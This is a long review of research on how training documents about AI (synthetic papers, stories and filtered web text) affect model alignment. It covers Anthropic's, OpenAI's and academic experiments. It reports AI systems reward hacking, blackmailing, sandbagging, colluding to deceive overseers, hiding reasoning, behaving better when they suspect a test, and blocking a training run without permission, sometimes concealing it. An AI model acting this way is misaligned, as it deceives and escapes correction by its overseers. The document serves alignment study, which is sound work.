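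Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this kind of training with about 56,000 generated documents, or roughly 200 million tokens, set in a world where AI developers have come to value reward hacking because it exposes faults that they can then fix. The documents are factual in style. One is a magazine feature, dated April 2035 and with an invented byline, that traces how the industry's view changed. It cites a monograph, several named researchers and a 61% fall in safety incidents, all made up. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through post-training, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

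The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the models on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The prompt described two ways to pass without solving the problem. For comparison, some models trained on the same problems without having seen the documents. For others, the training prompt included the reassurance that cheating is acceptable in this particular case, a technique called inoculation prompting. A further group trained on a version with the loopholes closed.

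#### What the model came to say

The documents changed the model's stated beliefs on every measure. Jose and Stastny adapted several tests from Slocum and colleagues and added some about cheating itself. The trained model spoke much more favourably of reward hacking than the original. It kept this view when a prompt told it that it had just been trained on something false, when asked to criticise its own answer, and through a four-turn argument with another model. It also gave more favourable assessments of cheating answers produced in training, whether the researchers presented them as its own or as another AI's. Some questions never mentioned reward hacking, such as one in which a software engineer moving into AI safety asked which professional certificates to get. A judge checked whether the reply treated the documents' invented world as real.

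#### What the model did

After learning to cheat, models trained on the documents behaved worse than models that were not. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from an automated auditor that probed the models in 101 scenarios, and two came from tests in which an AI could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The runs with the documents scored higher on all ten measures. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

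Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning. In the blackmail test, an AI learns that its company is about to install a system that detects misaligned thinking, and it has information it could use to stop this. The documents alone raised the score on that test from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and they note that critics have called scenarios of this type unrealistic. Without that test, the model trained on the documents started at 0.298 and the original at 0.265. Learning to cheat then raised the first score by 0.134 and the second by 0.033. So the documents, which were supposed to prevent emergent misalignment, seem to have made the model more susceptible to it.

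The model with the documents also learned to cheat faster and more reliably, which was the concern raised in the forum post. The faster learning probably doesn't explain the extra misalignment, because by the end the cheating models in both groups cheated almost every time, and misalignment stopped rising once cheating reached that level.

#### Why the two came apart

Jose and Stastny think the documents changed what the model said about cheating but didn't break its association between AIs that cheat and AIs that deceive and scheme. The model presumably learned that association in pretraining, from hundreds of billions of tokens or more. A few hundred million tokens can teach it to speak well of cheating, but may not be enough to undo the association. They might even strengthen it by adding much more text that discusses cheating alongside AI safety.

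To check that documents can influence later learning at all, the researchers wrote about 19,000 more, stating that AIs that reward hack also tend to judge ethical questions by consequences alone. The original model did not make this connection. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning changed the model's ethical answers much when used alone, but together they made it give clearly more answers based only on consequences. The documents had taught the model to associate reward hacking with this kind of ethical judgment, so learning to reward hack also led it to judge that way.

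This comparison makes their explanation plausible but doesn't establish it, because the two sets of documents differ in more than whether the link was new. One set was meant to prevent a change and the other to cause one, and misalignment is a much broader trait than a style of moral reasoning. Jose and Stastny also used only one model and one set of programming problems. They think a larger dose, or documents about the particular cheats in their test, might have worked better.

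Another possibility is that the documents described a different act from the one rewarded in training. In the magazine feature, the admirable AI finds a loophole and tells its developers about it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using loopholes, whether or not it told anyone. A model could sincerely accept that reporting loopholes is good conduct and still learn from its own behavior that it is the kind of AI that exploits them.

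The experiment also can't show whether the favourable verdict on reward hacking caused the harm, because no model was trained on the same number of neutral or disapproving documents before the same reinforcement learning. Given the rise that Golechha and colleagues saw with neutral documents, any large amount of text on the subject might have made the model worse.

### A marked context for bad behavior

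O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, tried a related approach with better results, at least in one model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, they wrote documents in which AIs behave badly only in a special mode and normally otherwise. The mode's name was a newly created token, so the model had no earlier associations with it. A typical document shows an AI giving dangerous medical advice in this mode, followed by a researcher's note explaining that the mode was the cause. Unlike the Anthropic documents, these usually demonstrate the behavior as well as describe it.

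The team trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of such text and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining data, and then on normal conversations. They then trained it to give risky advice, using a prompt that placed it in the special mode. Without that prompt, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompt but not on the documents. Misbehavior on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. Documents about deceptive AIs, or about AIs helping malicious users, also reduced risky advice, although they did not focus on it.

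The token initially had no meaning, so the result fits the idea that documents are better at creating associations than at replacing old ones. But the result did not hold reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts resembling those used in training could also bring the bad behavior back without the token. Inoculation prompting, which needs no documents, did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

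## Training on a mixture of genres

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave a model a concentrated set of documents about one subject late in its training. Internet discussion of AI is normally scattered through a model's training data, among hundreds of billions of tokens on other subjects. Tice and colleagues therefore pretrained models from scratch and varied the text about AI. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and describe it as the first controlled study of self-fulfilling misalignment. Their generated documents ranged from research papers to science fiction. OpenAI later used the same documents on a more capable model and got much weaker results.

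### Four models and two groups of questions

The models each have 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text, including its documents about AI. For a second, filtered model, Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to remove documents about AI and replaced them with repeats of the remaining documents. Two more models trained on ordinary web text plus generated documents about AI systems facing hard choices. The AIs in these documents chose badly in the misalignment-upsampled arm and well in the alignment-upsampled arm. The generated documents made up about 1% of the training text, or 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

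To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 multiple-choice questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question puts the model in a scenario and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, the AI notices a flaw that would let it copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, and it can either exploit the flaw or report it. The team wanted the misaligned action to bring an advantage useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources.

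Claude based 2,671 of the questions on blog posts, essays, podcasts and *AI 2027*, and the other 1,503 on an AI safety textbook. The team generated documents only for the first group and held out the textbook questions for evaluation. For each question in the first group, it produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar position takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The two sets describe the same dilemmas with opposite outcomes, so they match more closely than those in Anthropic's experiment on cheating.

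Small models often favor whichever option comes first, so the team asked each question eight times, using each of four wordings with the options in both orders. A model that guessed, or that always took the first option, would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. Several scores are close to 50%.

### What the base models chose

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for the four main arms and for models that received the generated documents late. Some of the late models got 500 million tokens of these documents during midtraining only. Others got the same amount in an extra stage after midtraining, mixed half and half with repeated text. The scores after post-training come from tests without a system prompt, the instructions that developers put at the start of a conversation.

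| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout training | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned AIs, after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
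| Aligned AIs, throughout training | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned AIs, after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the matched questions and 18 on the held-out ones. The web's ordinary discussion of AI therefore seems to make a base model predict worse conduct from an AI system. Ignorance can't easily explain the improvement, because a model that lacked the knowledge to answer would score closer to 50%, and the filtered model scored further from it. Position bias may explain a little of the gap. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option for its place in the list, which pulls a score toward 50% regardless of the options' content, but that bias was fairly modest for most prompts.

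Adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training had a surprisingly small effect. The rate at which the model chose the misaligned action rose from 45% to 51% on the matched questions, about what guessing would produce, and did not rise on the held-out ones. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect. The model trained on them chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time on matched questions and 6% on held-out ones. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples is much more effective than removing bad ones.

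The held-out questions are a fairly easy test of generalization. The same model wrote both the held-out and matched questions in the same format, and their subjects overlap, since a textbook on AI safety covers much the same risks as a blog about it. A trained model could do well on both groups by learning that an AI offered two options takes the more cooperative one. That would change what it expects of AIs, but it might not affect how it handles a task that offers no such choice.

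The misaligned documents did not raise the held-out rate when the model got them throughout training, but they did when it got them only later. Adding them only in midtraining raised the rate from 40% to 60%, and adding them after midtraining raised it to 68%, although these models read less than a tenth as much of the material as the model that got it throughout. Half the text in the stage after midtraining was generated documents, so the AI Futures Project's objection to concentrated late doses applies to that stage. Concentration doesn't explain the midtraining result, because the documents made up 1% of the text there, the same share as for the model that had them from the start.

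The model that had them from the start showed a sharp fall in its rate of misaligned choices in the first part of midtraining, although the share of bad documents in its training text had not changed. The team found no fault in its setup that would explain this.

All these numbers come from one training run per arm, since each run costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing time. The reported error margins, usually one or two points, measure how much the answers varied with the wording of the questions, not how much the results would vary between runs with different seeds. Chance probably doesn't explain the 36-point gap between the unfiltered and alignment-upsampled models, but it might explain the six-point rise from misaligned documents.

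### What remained after post-training

The team then gave every model the same post-training. The models trained first on 2.15 million sample conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of answers, learning to prefer the better answer in each pair. The team did not use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method commercial developers now use heavily.

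The benefit of the aligned documents persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the alignment-upsampled model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Without the prompt, the alignment-upsampled model's rate rose slightly during post-training, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this increase to the safety conversations, which mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests from users and had little to do with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

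Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AIs throughout training did better after post-training than both the unfiltered and filtered models, on both groups of questions and under every system prompt the team tried. The team suggests that a model that has seen plenty of bad conduct early may be easier to steer away from it later, as other researchers have found with toxic text. That would be evidence against the simplest version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis. But the models that got the same kind of documents late stayed about ten points worse than the unfiltered model, so the benefit may depend on early exposure. Each arm was run only once, so the result may also be due to chance.

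Filtering lost most of its advantage, and without a system prompt the filtered model was only about four points better than the unfiltered one. The gap widened when the prompt told the models "You are an AI assistant". That sentence raised the unfiltered model's rate from 35% to 41% on matched questions and from 29% to 39% on held-out ones, but barely changed the filtered model's rate. This fits the idea that ordinary web text gives the words "AI assistant" a bad reputation, and that removing the text removes much of that reputation. This is some of the study's better evidence for the proposed mechanism, though it rests on a comparison between two models.

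OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size that did not train on the generated documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without a system prompt, close to the alignment-upsampled model's 13%. Its pretraining data and post-training were both different, so it is unclear which of these led to its score. Still, a developer could reach a similar score without writing any stories or papers about virtuous AIs.

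The aligned documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. When the team trained all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the alignment-upsampled model recommended "absolute censorship". So training that rewards a narrow kind of bad conduct can quickly undo a model's good expectations of AI systems. Harmless further training on quiz questions and Python code left the models' misalignment rates about where they were after post-training.

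### What the blocklist removed

The filtered arm is the study's closest test of text written by people. Roughly, one part of the filter covered general discussion of AI, and the other covered negative portrayals of intelligent non-human beings, such as evil AI systems and HAL 9000. These parts may not correspond to nonfiction and fiction, and the study may not show which of the two caused the harm.

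Tice and colleagues filtered out hostile characters and general discussion together, then trained a single model on what was left. They didn't train a model with only one of the two removed. The drop from 45% to 31% is therefore the effect of the whole list of terms, and the experiment can't separate how much each part contributed.

The detailed rules also apply regardless of genre. Some terms are enough on their own to remove a document, including 32 names of fictional AIs (such as HAL 9000, Skynet, and GLaDOS from the video game *Portal*), 29 of AI safety organizations and nine of AI companies, as well as 151 general terms such as "LLM". The rules remove any other document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "ai" or "robot", and a word from lists of hostile verbs, unflattering adjectives and terms related to catastrophe. This removes both a story in which a robot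 kills its maker and a news report about a robot that kills a factory worker.

| Kind of term | Number of terms | Removes a document alone? | Genre it mostly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs | 32 | Yes | Fiction, reviews, essays that use them as examples |
| AI safety organizations | 29 | Yes | Factual-style text |
| AI companies | 9 | Yes | Factual-style text |
| General AI terms | 151 | Yes | Factual-style text, especially technical |
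| Intelligent entities | 128 | Only with a hostile or alarming term | Any |

The last column of the table is a judgment based on the terms, since nobody sorted the removed documents by genre. The team's report suggests they were mostly nonfiction. The rule that pairs an entity with a hostile word removed the most documents, followed by general AI terms. The most common individual triggers were technical phrases such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The team describes the removed material as mainly technical documents, articles and online essays on science, software, biology and military or government matters.

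It prints three of the removed documents, none of which is a story. One is a news report on a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about the Pentagon's use of AI. Another is an opinion piece on types of AI that ethical developers should avoid. The third is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on networking before a guest remarks that humans would be in permanent conflict with any equally intelligent species.

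On this evidence, most of the removed text was probably factual in style. That makes the result hard to reconcile with the claim that science fiction is the main cause, but it doesn't refute that claim. A few thousand vivid stories could in principle influence a model more than a much larger number of dull articles, and only a run that removed the stories alone would show whether they do.

The team did not consider genre when designing the filter. It labelled 529 documents by hand, putting technical discussion of misalignment in the same category as any portrayal of intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. It then adjusted the list of terms until the filter caught all 230 documents in that category while removing less than 10% of the training data. To catch them all, the filter also had to remove a good deal of irrelevant text. For example, the general term "transformer" would remove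 an article about electrical substations. The filter took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. To make up the difference in pretraining, the team trained the filtered model on about 46 billion tokens of other text a second time.

The filter therefore removed some ordinary writing about software and biology along with the text about killer robots. The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so losing that writing probably did no general harm. But a stricter experiment would include another arm, in which filtering on a list of unrelated terms removed the same amount of text.

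### What the generated documents mixed

The team also varied genre in the generated text. It used a single instruction for all of this text and changed only the type of document, which could be a research paper, news article, lecture transcript, textbook chapter, science fiction passage or film summary. Every version asked for an explanation of the AI's choice.

One dilemma could therefore yield documents in several genres in which the same AI made the same choice. In one example, an AI that checks another AI's code finds a security flaw, and reporting it will trigger an audit. The well-behaved set includes a research paper in which the checker reports the flaw because it was trained to put security first. In *The Watcher Within*, a film synopsis that OpenAI prints from the same set, an AI named Astra reviews the proposals of a companion, Quill, and chooses openness. In a research paper from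 the badly behaved set, a checker declares the flawed code safe so that it can keep its freedom to operate.

These are nearly the materials needed for a controlled comparison of genres. If Tice and colleagues had trained one model on the papers and another on the science fiction, both models would have been trained on the same dilemmas and decisions. Instead, they trained every upsampled model on the whole mixture, and they report no results by document type. Their experiment separates the effects of good and bad conduct, because the two sets share the same dilemmas. It also separates the effects of early and late exposure, but not those of papers and news, or of any factual-style document and fiction.

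The samples also suggest that the genres in the mixture differ less than real ones do. In one passage of science fiction, an AI named Nysa realizes that human testers are probing her for dangerous abilities, and she deliberately gives dull, cautious answers. Little happens after that. The passage describes four layers of her reasoning, then her preferences and her "propensities", a word taken from the instruction and unusual in fiction. A textbook chapter in the same set deals with what seems to be the same dilemma. It calls the behavior sandbagging, meaning that an AI underperforms on purpose in a test, and lists much the same reasons in bullet points. Without Nysa's name and the humming cooling fans, the story would be close to the chapter.

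Still, the samples differ in their attitude to the AI's conduct. The textbook chapter calls itself a cautionary case, says it doesn't endorse deception and says it will discuss safeguards. A news article about an invented "Veridian AI Safety Lab", in which an AI joins other AIs in deceiving their overseers, recommends several layers of protection. The science fiction is more forgiving. Nysa is "playing the long game", and nobody objects. A film summary, *The Quiet Signal*, presents an AI's decision to hide part of its reasoning as being for the greater good, although the humans in it worry.

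If that pattern holds across the whole set, factual-style documents and stories about bad AIs would both teach a model that such conduct happens, but the factual ones would teach that it is wrong and the stories that it is understandable. The two genres could push a model in different directions, and an average over the mixture would hide the difference. That might help explain why the misaligned documents had such a weak effect. But the team printed only one random sample of each type per set, which is too few to establish a pattern in millions of documents.

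The only arms that added just fiction used two collections of stories about good AIs. They did much worse than the mixture, but they also differed from it in other ways. One collection was about a character whose name is a special symbol. When prompted to answer as that character, the model trained on those stories made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that training text can shape the conduct of characters other than the AI assistant. But the model had also trained on filtered text, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices, so the stories can't account for the whole reduction.

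### OpenAI's test of the same documents

The small models couldn't manage long tasks with tools, so Tice and colleagues measured their answers to multiple-choice questions and could not observe how they would act. In March 2026, OpenAI tested the documents in a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini.

The researchers began with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misbehaving ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through post-training for reasoning, which combined sample answers with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three models did about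 equally well on tests of science and programming.

The researchers then gave the models three groups of tests, each further from the documents than the one before.

On the nearest test, the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the model trained on text about good AIs did best and the one trained on text about bad AIs did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the small models, and all three models scored much better overall. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on text about bad AIs improved and then slipped back, while the others stayed level or declined slightly. OpenAI concludes that the damage from the bad documents tends to disappear with reasoning training.

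Seven further tests put the models in conversations. One used anonymized ChatGPT conversations that had reliably led models to deceive. Each model wrote the next reply, and another model read its reasoning for signs of deception. Another test posed hard trade-offs in fields such as health and law, and scored concern for people's long-term welfare. A third was a lightly adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. On five of the seven tests, the models trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about bad AIs. The models trained on the good-AI documents did better on the blackmail test, but those trained on the bad-AI documents did better on the test of concern for human welfare, a result that no version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis would predict.

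In the last group of tests, the models worked as agents. Some tests, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gave a model a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others were programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, for example because they required an impossibly short program, so any model that passed had cheated. The results varied from test to test without a pattern. The model trained on good AIs did best in tests of collusion between AIs and of falsified logs, and worst in a test of checking a long document. On average across all the tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

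The collusion and log results make some sense, because the documents are about secret alliances and hidden mistakes. But a dozen or so scores would probably show some pattern by chance, and the researchers don't claim to have found one.

OpenAI did not sort the documents by type either, so its weak results on distant tests concern the mixture as a whole.

### The salience explanation

Both models trained on documents did at least as well as the model trained without them on every conversation test. They did substantially better on the blackmail test and the test of concern for human welfare. If documents worked by teaching a model what AIs are like, the documents about bad AIs should have made the model worse.

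OpenAI suggests that the documents mainly made alignment more prominent in the model's responses. On this account, it matters little whether the AI in a document reported the security flaw or hid it, because either way the model learned that an AI in that position faces a choice between right and wrong, and it then learned good behavior more efficiently during reinforcement learning.

This explanation also accounts for some puzzling results elsewhere. The small model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout was better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Training on Anthropic's documents stating that Claude does not cheat still led models to reason more about reward. In both cases, the subject of the documents seems to have had an effect separate from, or even opposed to, that of their claims.

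It isn't obvious, however, where the model would have picked up the good behavior that the documents supposedly helped it learn, because the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiment involved mathematics, code and factual questions, and the researchers had removed safety training. Scores on most of the conversation tests did improve during this training, but nobody knows why.

The comparison model also skipped the extra training stage. No copy was trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, so the improvement might come from the extra training itself and have nothing to do with alignment.

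OpenAI's researchers also raise the possibility that the documents made the models better at noticing when they are being tested, so that they behave better during tests but not elsewhere. This is plausible because Nysa's predicament is a test, and the textbook chapter on sandbagging explains why an AI might behave differently when it knows that testers are watching. A model that learned to notice tests would look more aligned in a staged blackmail scenario whether or not the AI in its training documents was honest. A test built on real conversations, like the one for deception, has fewer signs that it is a test, and on that test the two sets of documents produced similar scores.

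If the salience explanation is right, a story about a murderous computer and a paper on deceptive models would both make a model somewhat better behaved after post-training, provided each brings up the subject clearly enough, and filtering out either would be a mistake. But salience can't be the whole explanation, because the direction of the documents did matter on the questions closest to them. A model may learn both expectations about specific dilemmas and a general alertness to the subject that affects it more widely. The two could depend on genre in different ways, which no experiment with a single mixture can detect.

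### Dose and timing

Tice and colleagues could answer OpenAI's result in several ways, most obviously by arguing that the dose was too small. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents per arm, against 5.5 billion for the small models that had them throughout training, and it accepts that its dose may have been too small. But 500 million tokens added late were enough to change the small models drastically, and OpenAI's documents were not mixed with ordinary text, so the argument is weaker than the token counts alone suggest. Still, a larger model pretrained on far more text may need a larger dose to shift it. Nobody has published a series of runs showing how the effect grows with the amount of text, for either size of model.

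Timing is a better argument in principle. OpenAI added the documents after pretraining and did not test a model trained on them from the beginning. Early text might shape a model's idea of AI more deeply, so that less of the effect is lost in reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, the small models trained on the good documents throughout kept the lowest rates after post-training.

Yet this reply weakens Tice and colleagues' own case for late insertion, which they present as efficient because a developer can try it on an existing model without a new pretraining run. Their small model that got the good documents after midtraining, in a stage much like OpenAI's, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time after post-training, only two percentage points more than the model trained on ten times as much of this text from the start. Late insertion worked well there and poorly at OpenAI, so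 timing is probably not the main reason for the difference.

The later training differed more. The small models were trained on conversations and ranked answers, while OpenAI's went through reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. OpenAI's researchers write that, on the distant tests, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did. The AI Futures Project had predicted something like this.

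Documents may also work best in combination with training that teaches good behavior directly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated documents about a model specification, which states how a model should behave, and then on examples of aligned conduct. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misbehavior by models acting as agents. This suggests that the documents affect how a model interprets its later training. OpenAI did not give its models such later training because it wanted to see what the documents did alone.

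For documents about misbehaving AIs, an arm with early exposure would be valuable because timing may change the direction of their effect. In the small models, after post-training, those documents left a model better than the unfiltered one when they came early and worse when they came late. Ordinary science fiction and safety research reach commercial models early, scattered through pretraining. Most experiments add such text at the end because it is cheaper, so they could be wrong about the direction of its influence as well as its size.

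## Openly fictional stories and factual-style documents

Anthropic also adds its documents late in training. In their work on the blackmail test, Kutasov and colleagues used two kinds of material that OpenAI's documents had mixed together. One was a large set of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, written mainly to resemble ordinary web text, and the other was openly fictional stories about admirable AIs. Some models trained on the stories alone, some on the documents alone, and some on both. The team was trying to stop models from misbehaving and changed whatever seemed likely to help, so this was not a controlled comparison of fiction with factual-style text.

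### A test scenario as the opening of a story

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible reasons why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded this behavior. Training in other skills might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have left gaps, so that in unfamiliar settings the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers concluded that gaps were mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, while the blackmail test had the model run an email account on its own.

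Part of the evidence is a reinforcement learning run on a smaller model. Kutasov and colleagues report in the public article that misbehavior fell slightly during this run and then levelled off, so the training wasn't teaching the model to blackmail. But the run focused on the safety part of Anthropic's post-training, so it can't rule out side effects from training in coding and other skills.

The team thinks the model treats the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and plays the AI's part. If so, giving the AI a different name should weaken the model's good conduct, because post-training attaches that conduct to a character named Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the original blackmail test, in which the AI was named Alex.

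Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario about sabotaging cancer research and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude than when it had one of several randomly chosen names, but it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

Only the name changed, so the name must have caused the difference. It is less clear which character the model plays without the name Claude. A name like Alex could evoke a rogue computer from a film, but it could equally evoke an office worker about to be fired. The office worker is plausible because in *Story Imprinting* the Assistant took on traits from characters who were all human. The name Claude might also make the model suspect that Anthropic is testing it, and so behave better.

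An experiment from the original report complicates the story explanation. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 runs, the model decided that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in real use 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs that it called real and in 6.5% of those that it called an evaluation.

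The result fits both a model that behaves better when it suspects a test and one that is absorbed in a role. Characters in a thriller don't know they are in one, so a model playing such a character would also write that the emergency was real. A model that blackmails because it thinks it is in a story therefore need not do so more often when it recognises the situation as artificial. Anthropic also warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect what produced its action.

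Anthropic raised another possibility, a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off by the end. The prompt placed the affair and the planned shutdown close together, and a model may be inclined to use everything it has been given. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the compromising information but removed both the threat to the AI and the conflict over its goals. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, so the information alone was not enough to cause blackmail. However, removing the threat and the conflict also removed most of the plot, so the control doesn't show whether the models were following a dramatic script or pursuing a goal.

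### The stories Anthropic wrote

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) sets out the theory behind correcting a model with fiction. On this theory, post-training refines the Assistant, one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining, without changing its basic nature. It also holds that being an AI comes with "concerning baggage" from characters like HAL 9000 and the Terminator, so developers should add better role models to the training data. Because the theory groups real people, fictional characters and science fiction robots together as sources of characters, it gives no particular reason to expect a novel to affect a model more than a news feature with an equally vivid AI.

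For the first story experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used 14 million tokens of what they call clearly fictional stories. They began each prompt with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think, behave and rank its priorities. They then wrote that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI, and ended with a title for a base model to continue into a story. The AI in each story was supposed to act as the constitution requires, but the stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

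The Next Web wrongly reported that the dataset's fictional AI characters face "the same kinds of cornering scenarios" as Claude did and choose differently. Kutasov and colleagues did train some models on scenarios resembling the tests, but those were sample transcripts of an assistant at work, and the team treated them as a separate method. The distinction matters because stories that rehearsed the blackmail test could have improved the score just by teaching models the right answer to it.

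A later experiment used about 12,000 other stories, roughly 30 million tokens in total, meant to show an AI with good "mental health". The AI sets healthy boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes its inner monologue and how it deals with its emotions. Many of the stories are about awkward conversations with users, far from science fiction's usual tales of superintelligence. The team did not compare the two sets of stories using the same amount of training text.

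### What each figure compares

The team measured the effects with three honeypots, tests that tempt a model with an unethical way of reaching its goal. The honeypots covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table lists the main results for stories and documents.

| Training without the added text | Training with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample conversations only | 14 million tokens of stories, then sample conversations | Misbehavior fell significantly |
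| Constitution documents | Constitution documents plus about 30 million tokens of stories | Blackmail and other misbehavior fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 |
| Sample conversations only | Over 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, then sample conversations | Blackmail fell from over 60% to 25% |
| Sample conversations only | A large set of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories, then sample conversations | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

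The drop from 65% to 19% is the combined effect of the documents and the stories, measured against a model trained on neither, so it can't show how much the stories contributed. The 65% baseline comes from an experimental model that had gone through only a little ordinary conversation training, whereas the 96% in the original test came from Claude Opus 4, a finished commercial model.

The reduction by a factor of 1.3 to 3 comes closest to isolating the effect of the stories, because both sides of the comparison include the documents. But adding stories also made the training text longer. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as they enlarged the set of documents, up to about 350 million tokens, so another 30 million tokens of ordinary documents might also have reduced misbehavior. If the documents already came to 300 million tokens, a tenth more would hardly cut misbehavior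 to a third, so the stories probably contributed something the documents lacked in the cases where the reduction was close to threefold. A reduction by a factor of 1.3 could come entirely from the extra length.

Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. These scores can't be credited to stories. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios much like the tests, and from Opus 4.5 onward Anthropic combined documents with better sample conversations and more varied reinforcement learning. Anthropic also released no otherwise identical model trained without the stories.

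A perfect score on this evaluation doesn't mean that a model behaves well elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in other simulated jobs. In one, an AI agent at an AI company objects to a training run that its team has decided to proceed with. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked or altered the work without permission in 5 of 20 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20, though both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 trials and hid it in 11. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to produce failures, so these rates don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

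#### Lasting through reinforcement learning

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning mostly erased the effects of its documents. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues got more encouraging results. They trained three of four versions of a small model on the constitution documents, then put all four through reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout.

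The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning consisted of tasks meant to make a model harmless, whereas OpenAI's covered only other skills. A commercial model goes through both kinds. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would keep a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. None of the four versions had trained on stories alone, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of fiction lasts as long as that of documents.

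### Comparisons between kinds of document

Kutasov and colleagues also tried several kinds of document about the constitution. Some described Claude as an AI that follows it, and others said the same of AIs in general. A third kind was meant to build associations between good habits by asserting that an AI that follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in others.

Two other kinds of document were the most effective. Some imitated the text a model sees in pretraining, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Others discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Documents imitating pretraining text did best both at teaching the model the constitution and at reducing misbehavior. The team thinks that discussion lets a model explore the details of the constitution instead of receiving it as orders,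 and that the variety of formats also helped.

This result doesn't show that factual style works better than fiction, because the imitation web text included fiction. The instructions for writing it described stories about well-behaved AIs as "a great example" of what the team wanted. The experiment compared a varied imitation of the internet with more uniform sets of documents, so it can't separate the effect of the stories in that imitation from the effect of the blog posts.

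The instructions also called for different content in different genres. A blog post about the constitution should quote it, while a science fiction story shouldn't mention that it exists. Some documents were supposed to be neutral or even critical in tone. A model trained on the blog posts would therefore learn what the constitution contains and how people argue about it, while one trained on the stories would only get examples of an AI following it. If the posts taught the constitution better, that could simply be because they state what is in it.

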